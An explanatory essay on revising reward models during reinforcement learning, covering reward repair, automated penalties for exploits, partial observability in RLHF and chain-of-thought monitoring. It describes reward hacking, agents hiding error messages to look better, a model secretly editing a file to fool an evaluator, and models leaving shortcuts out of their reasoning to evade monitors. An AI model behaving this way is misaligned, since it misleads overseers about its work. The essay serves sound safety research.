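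Correcting a reward late may also leave people without the information they need. The users a feed has harmed most may be the first to leave, and surveys of those who remain will make it look better than it was. Researchers can always ask the judge about more answers from the original model during training, but after deployment the original conditions no longer exist for anyone to judge.

The experiments therefore probably understate the harm from revising a deployed agent's reward too late. But they show that even when nothing outside the computer has changed, a better reward doesn't necessarily undo the effects of a worse one.

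### Better feedback allows longer intervals

How long a reward model stays useful depends partly on the feedback it is trained on. Ye and Benton trained one version on the expert's full critiques and another on only the numerical scores, using the same amount of data. The version trained on scores led to overoptimisation within 200 steps of every update. The version trained on critiques could go 800 steps between updates and still match the results of training the agent directly on the expert's scores.

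They also tried to use fewer judgments by giving the reward model written grading instructions instead of retraining it. Every 50 steps, they asked the expert to judge 100 stories and revised the instructions if quality had clearly fallen. This needed about 3,000 judgments in total, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training, but achieved at most 35% of the possible improvement. Nearly all of that improvement came by the first revision. They used most of the judgments to check for overoptimisation and to choose between sets of instructions.

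A fixed timetable would have avoided many of those checks, but overoptimisation began at considerably different points in different runs, even when the training data was identical. A timetable would have to be early enough for the run that failed first. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so they couldn't estimate how early that might be.

In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments and a stronger Claude model judged them. Overoptimisation was more sudden, and revising the grading instructions did no better than leaving them unchanged. Retraining the reward model on full critiques again matched direct training while using about a tenth as many judgments.

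### Updating after every 64 choices

Developers can use much shorter intervals if they adjust the existing models instead of training new ones each time. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. After every 64 choices between pairs of answers, their system slightly adjusts the reward model and then the chatbot.

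For comparison, Asghari and colleagues trained one chatbot with a reward model that they never updated, and another with a reward model that they retrained from scratch after every 25,600 choices. Over 200,000 choices, the second approach allows seven complete retrainings, while their own method allows more than 3,000 small updates. They note that periodic retraining works better as the interval shrinks, but that training new models soon becomes too expensive.

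The system also selects which answers a judge compares. It generates 16 answers to each prompt and uses 100 small networks, attached to the reward model, to predict which of two answers a judge would choose. It then submits the pair for which their predictions differ most. When asked to classify the sentiment of a comment, for example, it would submit "positive" and "neutral", since a judge's choice between "positive" and "positive sentiment" would give almost no information.

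This system needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the results of the fixed reward model trained on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project that it would need a million choices to match the fixed reward model trained on a billion, a thousandfold reduction. That projection extends the fixed reward model's curve to 5,000 times as many choices as they used in training, so it is much less certain than the tenfold reduction they measured. The reduction also comes from both frequent updates and careful selection of pairs. Frequent updates with randomly selected pairs still beat the fixed reward model, but by less.

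With frequent updating, earlier versions of the method improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply, which the researchers call "tanking". Gao and colleagues' formula doesn't account for this, since it predicts that shorter rounds are always better. Going back to an earlier version or training more slowly limited the decline but lowered the best score the chatbot reached.

Asghari and colleagues fixed this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to the training signal for each answer. Without the nudge, the signal is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a judge would choose that answer over the alternative, minus one half. If the estimate is 70% for the better answer, that answer receives +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. Adding a constant of 0.05 changes these signals to +0.25 and −0.15.

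The nudge prevented tanking, and training was no slower. A plausible explanation, which the paper doesn't test, is that discouraging bad answers too strongly can push the chatbot towards answers nobody has judged, because making an answer less likely doesn't determine what the chatbot writes instead. The system also penalises the chatbot for diverging from a running average of its recent versions, which is much like the moving reference point Huang and colleagues recommend.

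The judges in this study were simulated. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that had learned from real human feedback, estimated the probability that a person would prefer each answer, and the system then chose between answers at random according to those probabilities. This reproduces some of the inconsistency of human judgment. But the same simulator also graded the finished chatbots, so the tests measured how quickly the chatbots learned to produce answers it scored highly and couldn't detect whether a chatbot had learned to exploit its errors.

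A simulated judge also answers immediately, whereas Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers took about five weeks to supply 22,000 comparisons, or roughly two and a half hours for every 64. At that rate, Asghari and colleagues' system could update the reward almost 70 times a week instead of once, but would spend most of its time waiting for people to answer.

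## Repairing a faulty reward once the fault has been seen

Retraining a reward model requires a steady supply of judgments, which people give slowly. Developers who already have a roughly sensible reward can ask for fewer judgments by keeping that reward and correcting only the faults the agent has exploited. They can also have another model write the corrections, since a model can read about as fast as the agent writes.

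### A correction learned from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, treat the true reward as a hand-written reward plus an unknown correction, and train a neural network to estimate the correction. The estimate starts at zero, and each round of repair has four steps.

1. The developers train an agent on the hand-written reward plus the current correction.
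2. They record k runs of this agent and k runs of a reference agent, such as an older controller or one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. A judge compares every run of the new agent with every run of the reference agent, which makes k² comparisons.
4. The developers add the answers to those from earlier rounds and fit the correction again from scratch.

This method keeps all the old comparisons and restarts the agent in every round, as did the most reliable version of iterated RLHF in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

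A tomato-watering task shows why the reference agent matters. The agent has to water all the tomatoes in a small grid, but the hand-written reward counts any tomato that looks watered. Standing at a sprinkler makes them all look watered, so the agent goes there and stays. A rival method compared this agent's runs only with each other. The judge preferred runs that passed more tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler, so the correction raised the reward for that route and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. Comparing the agent's runs with those of a reference agent that watered only three tomatoes was enough to show that standing at the sprinkler was a mistake.

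A comparison of two runs doesn't show which run's reward is wrong, since raising the better run's reward or lowering the worse run's would fit the answer equally well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore add two terms to the fitting procedure. One keeps the correction near zero on pairs that the hand-written reward already ranked correctly. On wrongly ranked pairs, the other keeps the correction near zero for the better run, so most of the change lowers the worse run's reward. Without these terms, the new agent learned to stick to the reference agent's three tomatoes and didn't look for others. Both terms weaken as correctly ranked pairs accumulate.

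This can save many comparisons. Suppose an agent chooses among 100 options, and the hand-written reward ranks a bad option first and the best one second. If the reference agent picks a mediocre option, a single comparison lowers the bad option's rank and the agent switches to the best one. Comparing options at random would take 50 attempts on average to include the bad one.

In the same example, the repair can stop before it finds the best option. This happens if the second option is better than the reference agent's choice but not the best available, because every further comparison then confirms the current ranking.

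### Two guarantees for two versions

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a limit on regret, which is the true reward lost over T rounds because the agents being compared were not the best possible. It applies to a version of the method that sometimes sets the reference agent aside. When another pair of plausible agents would be much more informative, this version compares that pair instead. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret is at most proportional to

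C₁ · (κ√λ·W + κ√d + BW√d) · √(Td).

Here d is the number of features that describe a run, B limits the size of the features, and W limits the size of their weights in the true reward. κ is large when even big changes in reward may barely affect the judge's answers, and λ is a small constant used in the estimation. C₁ sets how much more informative another pair must be before the method switches to it. Regret grows with √T, so running four times as many rounds doubles the total regret and halves the average regret per round.

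The proof assumes that the true reward of a run is a weighted sum of known features, and that the judge's answers follow the formula reward models use to turn a difference in scores into a preference. It also assumes that the designers know how the world responds to each action. Without that knowledge, the limit on regret still grows with √T, but it also increases with the number of possible states and actions, so it is not useful in a world whose state varies continuously. In simulations of three tiny worlds with six states each, regret grew more slowly than √T, but the researchers had to make the method much more confident than the theorem allows. Otherwise, it might never have ruled out any behaviour in a practical number of rounds.

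Their main tests used the simpler version, which always compares the new agent with the reference agent. It has a different guarantee, which is that if an update leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, that behaviour is at least as good as the reference agent's. This bounds the loss relative to the reference agent, but only once the repair has settled. Agents trained in earlier rounds may do much worse. The proof also requires a judge who never makes a mistake, compares every run the two agents could produce, and rates each run by how far its actions fell short of the best ones.

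### Thousands of comparisons per round

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks in which a plausible reward leads to bad behaviour.

| Task | Fault in the hand-written reward | What the agent did | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | Left out the political cost of lockdowns | Kept strict rules when infections were low | 6,241 |
| Insulin for type 1 diabetes | Put the cost of treatment first | Sacrificed the patient's health to save money | 1,521 |
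| Motorway traffic | Rewarded average speed | Blocked the slip road so that other cars couldn't join | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Counted tomatoes that looked watered | Stayed at the sprinkler | 361 |

A program that knew the true reward answered the comparisons instead of people, with random errors that were most common when two runs were almost equally good. At one comparison a minute, a person would need about 104 hours for a single round of the pandemic task and 25 hours for the insulin task. Much of the pandemic work would be repetitive, because the 6,241 comparisons involve only 158 different runs, which a perfectly consistent judge could rank with about 1,000 comparisons. But each run records 192 successive decisions about lockdowns and their consequences, which few people could assess in a minute.

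After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced much better agents than any rival method did in every task except traffic, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. In nine repetitions of each test, no rival did significantly better at any point after the comparisons began. With learning from scratch, extra comparisons sometimes made the agent worse. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato task, the reward learned from scratch gave the agent credit for being on a tomato square, so the agent found one tomato and stayed there.

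The advantage depends on having a reasonable reward to repair. When the researchers started with a random reward in the tomato task, the method failed to recover good performance, and they suggest learning from scratch in such cases. The quality of the reference agent mattered much less, and even one that behaved at random gave similar results. Slightly noisier feedback made no difference, but performance fell when there was enough noise to lower the judge's accuracy to 75% on comparisons it had previously answered correctly 90% of the time.

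### How long a repair lasts

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested whether their repaired rewards would work for new agents. In the insulin, pandemic and traffic tasks, agents trained from new random seeds for the same length of time did almost as well as possible. With much longer training, the pandemic agent improved and the traffic agent did no worse, but the insulin agent eventually deteriorated.

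A plausible explanation is that each round of repair trained the insulin agent for only 150 iterations, so the judge never saw how an agent behaves after many more.

Like the safe distance in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's game, this limit depends on how far the agent has optimised, not on how long that takes.

These tests give no way to predict where a repair will fail, since the repaired traffic and pandemic rewards still worked with the extra training. The researchers advise training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair. For an agent that keeps learning after deployment, this advice implies that people must supply new comparisons before it has trained further than the agents they have already judged.

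### A language model that looks for exploits

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) repair the reward while training continues. They trained one chatbot to act as a counsellor and another to write short stories. In both cases, a reward model based on human preferences scored each reply, and their system, Dynalize, subtracted half a point for every penalty the reply triggered.

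Training lasted 200 steps, and at each step the chatbot wrote 16 replies to each of 32 prompts. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, read 32 of the latest replies with their scores. Labels marked the replies that had scored above the average for their prompt, because training reinforces those. GLM 5.2 looked for flaws that the high-scoring replies shared and described each as a rule that another model could check on a single reply. The system kept a rule only if the flaw appeared in replies to at least two prompts and no existing penalty covered it. It added at most one penalty at a time.

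This work ran in the background, and a new penalty took effect with the next batch of replies. At each step, a smaller, faster model checked all 512 replies against every active penalty. The system dropped a penalty when none of the sampled replies triggered it any longer, but the penalty could return later.

Baldo and colleagues used separate benchmarks, graded by language models, to estimate the true quality of the replies.

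| Task and scale | Reward model alone, best | Reward model alone, final | With penalties, best | With penalties, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (1 to 6) | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Story writing (0 to 100) | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With penalties, both chatbots reached a higher peak and then lost less than half as much. Some drop from the peak would be likely even without overoptimisation, because the highest of many measurements is partly luck. Even so, the figures suggest that penalties slow overoptimisation considerably, though it is unclear whether they end it. When the counselling chatbot trained on whole conversations with a simulated patient, it also exploited the reward model, and penalties helped there too.

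Many of the exploits were habits that would be harmless in a single reply. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic".

### Faults have to spread before anyone sees them

Dynalize did not slow the spread of "Okay" until a penalty explicitly covered it. A penalty whose examples include "Okay, so" came at step 47, after the chatbot had written about 24,000 replies. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent an exploit and can only respond once it appears in the chatbot's output.

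Rare faults are especially hard to catch this way. If a fault occurs at random in 10% of replies, a sample of 32 replies has about an 84% chance of showing it for at least two prompts. If it occurs in 1% of replies, the chance is about 4%. A fault in one reply in a thousand would have only about a 2% chance of appearing that often in even one of the 40 inspections in a training run. Missing a verbal tic hardly matters, but missing a counsellor's occasional dangerous advice could matter a great deal.

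Developers can remove some faults before training. Many now reward chatbots using rubrics, written lists of criteria that a language model applies to each answer. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair defects in rubrics before the chatbot can exploit them, as a complement to repairs during training. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which leaves out some criteria at random at each step so that the chatbot never optimises the same list twice.

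Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the counselling reward model itself. They added about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000. In each new comparison, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and the rejected one triggered at least one. A new chatbot trained on the revised reward model still overoptimised, mostly by exploiting different faults. Many of the original penalties had been for padding, but one of the new ones was for replies as curt as "Night." As in Ye and Benton's experiment, a standard accuracy test did not reveal the problem, since the reward model's score only rose from 78.5% to 78.6%.

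The researchers conclude that developers need to find exploits as training proceeds. Their experiment supports this only for a single repair, because they retrained the reward model once. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that repeated retraining would have worked better.

### When the reviser disagrees with the experts

People could not check 512 replies at every step of training, so only a language model can practically revise the reward at that pace. But the reward then depends on what the language model classifies as a flaw.

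The counselling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' annotations. When it scores a habit highly, the psychologists may have valued that habit, or the model may have generalized wrongly from their annotations. GLM 5.2 decides which is the case without consulting them. Two of its penalties are for introducing an observation with words such as "tell me if this misses the mark" and for repeatedly reassuring people that they needn't do an exercise perfectly. Either habit would be tiresome in every reply, but a psychologist might sometimes want a counsellor to say these things. New human comparisons could settle the question, but the method doesn't include any.

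The benefits were also greatest in an area that language models can easily judge. On the five-part counselling benchmark, the score for natural, unformulaic language rose by 1.14 points compared with training on the reward model alone, while the score for clinical accuracy and competence rose by 0.19. The gain in natural language accounts for about half of the overall improvement.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models recognise exploits. The researchers gave six inexpensive models 5,021 examples of AI behaviour and asked whether the AI in each example had satisfied an evaluation without doing the intended task. The best model was right more than 93% of the time. However, on records of agents using tools over many steps, the accuracy of four of the stronger models was 11 to 16 percentage points lower, and the share of real exploits they caught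 was 25 to 28 points lower. These records also differed from the others in length and subject, so the use of tools may not be the cause. Larger models would probably do better, but they would also have to supervise more capable agents.

Penalising a good reply is also harmful, because it teaches the agent to avoid such replies. The weakest model in Quan and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 35% of the clean examples, and the model that made this mistake least often flagged 2.2%. At those rates, a batch of 512 good replies would receive about 180 and about 11 undeserved penalties, respectively.

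### A reward model that learns from its own scores

A developer can even do without a separate reviser. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, trained a reward model on its own judgments of the chatbot's latest answers, with no new human labels. The chatbot writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them and predicts their average score. Answers that score well above the prediction become good examples, and those that score well below it become bad ones. The reward model then learns to separate the two groups more sharply, and the process repeats at every training step.

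The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. It reached only 76.5% when the researchers stopped the chatbot from changing, so part of the gain depended on new material from the changing chatbot. A new chatbot trained with the improved reward model also did better in tests judged by another language model.

But the procedure adds no new information about what people want, so it can reinforce an existing bias, such as a preference for long answers. Small details of the procedure can also determine whether accuracy improves. When Wang and colleagues replaced the predicted average with the actual average of the 16 scores, accuracy fell to about 69%. They could tell improvement from damage only because the benchmarks had independent answers. They worked with small models and did not ask people which chatbot they preferred.

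### Who checks the reviser

Baldo and colleagues describe no human review of the penalties, before or after they take effect. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, graded the benchmarks and played the patients in the counselling tests. To check for bias, the researchers had two other language models grade the same counselling conversations, and both also favoured the chatbot trained with penalties. This makes it less likely that GLM 5.2 was just rewarding obedience to its own rules, but different language models may have the same blind spots. Only GLM 5.2 graded the story-writing results.

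*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests comparing rubric scores with human preferences, since a growing gap may mean that the chatbot is meeting the wording of the criteria but not their purpose. People could check a small sample this way at regular intervals while the machine kept revising.

They could also review the penalties themselves. GLM 5.2 produced only 20 in the whole counselling run, which a psychologist could read in an hour, but people can't apply those penalties to about 100,000 replies. If the psychologist took a day to respond, the developers could pause training or let each penalty take effect provisionally. In the second case, the chatbot might learn to avoid something useful before anyone withdrew a bad penalty.

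Reviewing penalties would not reveal the exploits that GLM 5.2 missed, because those produce no penalty. To find them, people would still have to read some of the chatbot's replies, including some that were not penalized, and consider that the penalties may have taught it to hide a fault instead of correcting it.

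## When people see only part of what the agent does

People who revise a reward can respond only to what they see or suspect. Suppose the recommender's dashboard shows ad revenue (A), content diversity (C) and well-being (D), but not engagement quality (B). The feed starts at (1, 5, 5, 7), and people tell the slow agent, which moves 0.1 units an hour, to raise ad revenue. In the worst case, the agent takes all the resources it needs from engagement quality.

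| Hours | A | B (hidden) | Visible total (A + C + D) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| 15 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 18.9 |
| 30 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 15.6 | 19.2 |
| 45 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 16.5 | 18.9 |
| 60 | 5 | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| 70 | 5.1 | 0 | 17.1 | 17.1 |

The visible total rises for the whole 70 hours, although true utility peaks after 30 and ends below its starting level. People who check only the visible total see an improvement every time, however often they check. Neth's stopping rule also fails, even though Neth proposed it partly because people can't measure every attribute. But if people also measured quality, three checks 15 hours apart would show true utility at 18.9, 19.2 and 18.9, and they could stop the agent while keeping most of the gain.

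The outcome also depends on what people believe about the attribute they can't see. Someone who assumes that quality is still 5 will think the final feed is worth 22.1, five points too high. Someone who knows the resource limit can work out that quality is at most 1 when the dashboard shows 5, 5 and 7, because the squares of those numbers already add up to 99 out of a possible 100.

### Rewarding how things look

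Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what partial sight does to RLHF. In their model, a human compares two runs of an agent's work. The agent sees everything that happens, but the human sees only an observation of each run, such as a log file. The human has beliefs about which runs could have produced each log, and averages true utility over those possibilities. The probability that they prefer the first log is

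1 / (1 + e^(−β(V₁ − V₂))),

where V₁ and V₂ are the two averages and β measures how consistently the human picks the log with the higher average.

This average is a run's apparent utility. Standard RLHF is based on the assumption that the human saw everything, so it treats apparent utility as true utility. Lang and colleagues prove that if a given run always produces the same log, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns apparent utility exactly, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. Training against that reward model favours whichever behaviour looks best to the human.

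To someone who always assumes that quality (B) is 5, the recommender's utility appears to be A + C + D + 5. This proxy leaves out B, so an agent that fully optimises it drives quality to zero. The feed is then worth 17.3 but appears to be worth 22.3.

Lang and colleagues define two ways such training can go wrong. Both compare the agent with a reference agent and depend on how much the human overestimates or underestimates true utility, averaged over each agent's runs.

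- **Deceptive inflation:** the agent causes more overestimation than the reference agent and has higher apparent utility.
- **Overjustification:** the agent causes less underestimation than the reference agent but has lower true utility.

Overjustification can be harmful even though the human ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could summarise the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting planning. If the student instead spends the full hour proving how much work they did, the adviser learns more about the past week but has no time to help with the next one.

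Theorem 4.5 connects these definitions to RLHF. If RLHF favours an agent that is not truly best, and another agent is truly best but not favoured by RLHF, then the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second.

This follows because, on average, apparent utility equals true utility plus overestimation minus underestimation. The favoured agent looks better than the best agent but does worse, so it must cause more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation counts as deceptive inflation because the agent also looks better, and less underestimation counts as overjustification because the agent also does worse.

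Neither definition requires intent, so an agent can meet the definition of deceptive inflation without planning to mislead, simply because training reinforced whatever the human scored highly.

### An agent that hides its errors

In Lang and colleagues' first example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on graphics chips. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point and installing CUDA another 10, while a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the log shows only that the drivers were installed, just as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA. The human dislikes concealment, so a hidden failure subtracts an extra r points.

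Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time and r is 1. When the log mentions only the drivers, the human thinks the agent is equally likely to have hidden a failure or to have stopped after installing the drivers.

| Plan after installing the drivers | True utility | Apparent utility |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

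A run with a visible failure is worth −4, and the human scores it correctly. A run with a hidden failure is worth −5, but the human averages this with the 1 point for an agent that stopped early and scores the run at −2. The plan that hides errors therefore looks one point better than the plan that logs them, although it is really half a point worse. RLHF chooses the plan that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation.

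In this example, hiding errors looks better than logging them whenever the human thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below 5/(5 + r), or about 83% when r is 1. A stronger dislike of concealment (a larger r) lowers this threshold, but it has little effect if the human rarely suspects concealment. If they think only 1% of these short logs hide a failure, r would have to exceed 495 points before RLHF stopped rewarding concealment.

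Greater suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the best plan is to stop after the drivers. A human who is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure scores that plan at −4.4, although its true value is 1. Trying to install CUDA and logging the likely failure scores −2.5, so RLHF chooses that instead, because the logged failure proves that the agent isn't hiding one. In this example, whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, stopping is best, but RLHF won't choose it at any level of suspicion.

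The human could avoid these mistakes if they knew that the agent always tried to install CUDA and always hid errors. They would realise that every short log meant a failure, so they would value the plan correctly at 3 and prefer honest logging. Lang and colleagues point out that a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaved and how the world worked could give correct feedback without observing anything.

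Repeated revision might bring people closer to this knowledge. For example, a user might discover a hidden failure when a program that needs CUDA fails to run, and become more suspicious of short logs. But they would learn this from running the program, since they could not have found the failure by reading more logs of the same kind.

### An agent that logs too much

In the second example, the agent installs Python and then may try to install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. By default, the agent logs only errors, so the log looks the same whether NumPy installed successfully or the agent never tried. The agent can instead produce a long, detailed log, which confirms success but annoys the human.

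All values here and in the table are relative to the true utility of stopping after Python. A silent success is worth 5 points and a failure is worth −1. Suppose that a success with the detailed log is worth 4 and that NumPy installs half the time. The table compares how the plans look to a sceptic, who thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log means success, and to a trusting person, who puts the chance at 90%.

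| Plan after installing Python | True utility | Apparent utility to the sceptic | Apparent utility to the trusting person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install NumPy with the default log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The default log is the best choice, but RLHF doesn't select it for either person. With the sceptic's feedback, RLHF selects the detailed log, which is overjustification. With the trusting person's feedback, it selects an agent that never tries to install NumPy, since that agent gets most of the credit for a success without risking a visible failure. RLHF switches from the first plan to the second when the human's trust reaches 30%. The default log doesn't look best at any level of trust, because trying to install NumPy can produce an error message that doing nothing would avoid.

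Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training reward models on the choices of a simulated human, then finding the best plan under each reward model. They varied the human's beliefs and the size of the penalties. In the CUDA example, the chosen plan changed exactly where the theory predicted. In the NumPy example, the predictions were wrong in only four cases.

These examples have only a few possible runs, and the simulated human weighs probabilities in a way that real people don't. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption about the human optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites some evidence from language models. In an experiment by Denison and colleagues, a model secretly edited a file so that a simulated evaluator would believe it had completed a checklist.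 In work by Wen and colleagues, models misled people who had too little time or expertise to check answers and code properly. Users who rate a chatbot's answers are often in a similar position because they usually haven't read the web pages it used.

### What unlimited feedback can't settle

Standard RLHF makes these mistakes partly because it assumes the human saw everything. If developers knew exactly what the human saw and believed, they could account for that when interpreting the feedback. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the true utility completely and sometimes leaves a dangerous gap.

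It works in the NumPy example. The developers can't directly observe how the human values stopping after Python, because that run produces the same log as a silent success. But they can work it out from other runs:

1. An attempt to install NumPy without Python always fails visibly. Comparing that run with one in which the agent does nothing shows that a failure costs 1 point.
2. When the agent installs Python and then visibly fails to install NumPy, the run must be worth 1 point less than stopping after Python.
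3. The sceptic scores the ambiguous log 0.5 points above stopping. If the sceptic believes there is a 10% chance that the log means success, a silent success must be worth 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5 points more than stopping.

These are the correct values, so an agent trained on them will install NumPy with the default log. The sceptic still can't tell the two runs apart, but the developers can work out the value of each.

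The same approach fails in the CUDA example. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether the agent left error messages on or switched them off. Both runs are worth 11. If the human thinks the two are equally likely, their feedback reveals only that the average is 11. The feedback would be the same if a success with error messages on were worth −89 and one with them off were worth 111. A reward model could learn those values and then train the agent to switch off error messages every time.

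By Theorem 5.2, a change to the rewards leaves the human's choices the same if, for every log, its effect averages to zero over the runs that the human thinks could lie behind that log. No number of comparisons can then reveal whether the change is present. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes in the value of runs the ambiguity. Feedback determines true utility, apart from a constant, only when no such change affects the value of any run.

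In the CUDA example, collecting more comparisons does not reduce the ambiguity, but adding one line to the log would remove it. If the log recorded each command, the human could see whether the agent had discarded errors, and no two runs would look the same. The developers could then learn something from a few comparisons that they could not learn from a million with the original log.

Lang and colleagues tested the corrected method in two versions of each example. Ordinary RLHF found the best plan in none of the four cases, while the corrected method found it in three. The corrected method failed in the CUDA case described above, where the agent still hid its errors. It succeeded in the other CUDA case although the ambiguity remained, which the researchers attribute to luck. They also give an example in which a reward that fits all the feedback can produce a worse agent than rewarding appearances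 does.

The correction also requires fairly accurate knowledge of what the human believes. When there is no ambiguity, Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough error about the human's beliefs causes only a limited error in the inferred utility. How small it has to be depends on the case. Suppose the sceptic in the NumPy example believes there is a 10% chance that a silent log means success, but the developers think the figure is 15%. They will value a silent success at 3.3 points instead of 5. That is less than the 4 points for a success with a detailed log, so they will train the agent to write detailed logs again. Any estimate above 12.5% would have the same effect.

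### Modelling what people believe

A person can't realistically have a probability in mind for every run that could have produced a log, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code works or has a security flaw. In their model, a run's true utility is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the human values it. The human scores the run using the same values, but based on the features they believe it has.

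To work backwards from the score to true utility, developers need to know:

- which features the human cares about;
- how strongly each feature is really present in every possible run;
- how strongly the human believes each feature is present in the runs they judge.

They don't need to know how much the human values each feature, because they infer that from the feedback. They can also use anything they already know about those values, for example, that the human would treat two mirror-image situations alike.

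In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator scores four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Because the evaluator never thinks they have seen a flaw, their scores contain no information about how much they dislike flaws. A reward that gives the agent extra points for creating security flaws would fit the feedback perfectly.

The solution is to have the evaluator also score a program with a flaw they do notice. Suppose they give the first flawed program a score of 3, and give −7 to a program that seems the same except for the flaw they notice. If the developers know that the evaluator missed a flaw in the first program, they can infer that a flaw lowers the score by 10 points and correct the first score to −7 as well.

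More generally, by Theorem 2.11, true utility can be recovered if the real features of every possible run are a weighted combination of the features the human believed they saw. The human's beliefs must vary enough to reveal how they value each feature, but they don't have to be correct for every run. In the recommender, someone who always assumes that quality is 5 gives every feed the same credit for quality. This credit cancels out when they compare feeds, so their choices never show how much they care about quality. Noticing poor quality in a single feed could supply the missing information.

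I think the second item on the list is the hardest to satisfy. To correct for a missed security flaw, the developers have to know that the flaw is there, and if they do, they could often point it out to the evaluator. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs is more useful when the explanation would take too long or the evaluator couldn't understand it, but developers are also least likely to know the truth themselves in those cases.

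Lang and Forré suggest getting this knowledge from a highly capable AI model. Researchers have found that many concepts people use correspond to simple patterns in the internal activity of language models, so developers might be able to use this activity instead of an explicit list of features. A second version of the model would imitate the evaluator, including what the evaluator fails to notice. The two versions could differ somewhat from the evaluator's way of thinking, as long as a fixed linear formula could translate their features and beliefs into the evaluator's.

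Lang and Forré call the imitation step the most speculative part of their proposal. One option is to tell the model to think like a typical human evaluator. But even if it writes what an evaluator would write, its internal activity may still represent the flaw the evaluator would miss. The reward would then be corrected as if the evaluator had known about the flaw. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

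Designers can also improve feedback without modelling beliefs. Lang and colleagues mention combining many low-effort judgments based on partial observations with fewer high-effort judgments based on full ones. For the recommender, this could mean reading the dashboard every hour and surveying users about quality every 15 hours. Another option is to let people ask the agent about what they can't see, but that helps only if they get truthful answers and understand them.

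### When revision removes the evidence

Revising a reward can reduce what people see. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to search it for signs of misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* describes a tentative consensus among AI companies that this written reasoning is worth preserving.

Developers can lose the evidence in a model's reasoning by penalising the shortcuts that appear there. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks, and 90 of them appear in its reasoning. The developers start penalising every shortcut that appears there. After more training, the model takes 80 shortcuts in a similar batch, but only 40 appear in its reasoning. Judged by the reasoning alone, shortcuts have fallen by more than half. The total has fallen by only a fifth, and the number missing from the reasoning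 has risen from 10 to 40.

This closely resembles the CUDA example. The developers want the model to take fewer shortcuts, but they penalize it for mentioning them, so it can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them. A person relying on the written reasoning misses one shortcut in ten before the penalty and half afterwards.

Losing evidence can also make later penalties less effective. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training with an imperfect monitor can favour breaking a rule whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose that a model gains 1 point by taking a shortcut but loses 1.3 points if a monitor catches it, and that the monitor catches only the shortcuts the model mentions. In the example above, the monitor would at first catch 90% of shortcuts, and the model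 would lose 0.17 points on average by taking one. Later the monitor would catch only half of them, and the model would gain 0.35 points on average despite the same penalty.

Google avoids using its monitors' findings directly as a training signal, to keep its models' reasoning useful for monitoring. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's review of the safety report for Google's model of that name, quotes the company as saying that it instead uses the findings to help harden its training environments. For example, if a monitor finds that a model passed a coding test by editing the test, developers can make the test file impossible to edit. The shortcut then stops working whether or not the model mentions it, so the model has no new reason to leave it out of its reasoning.

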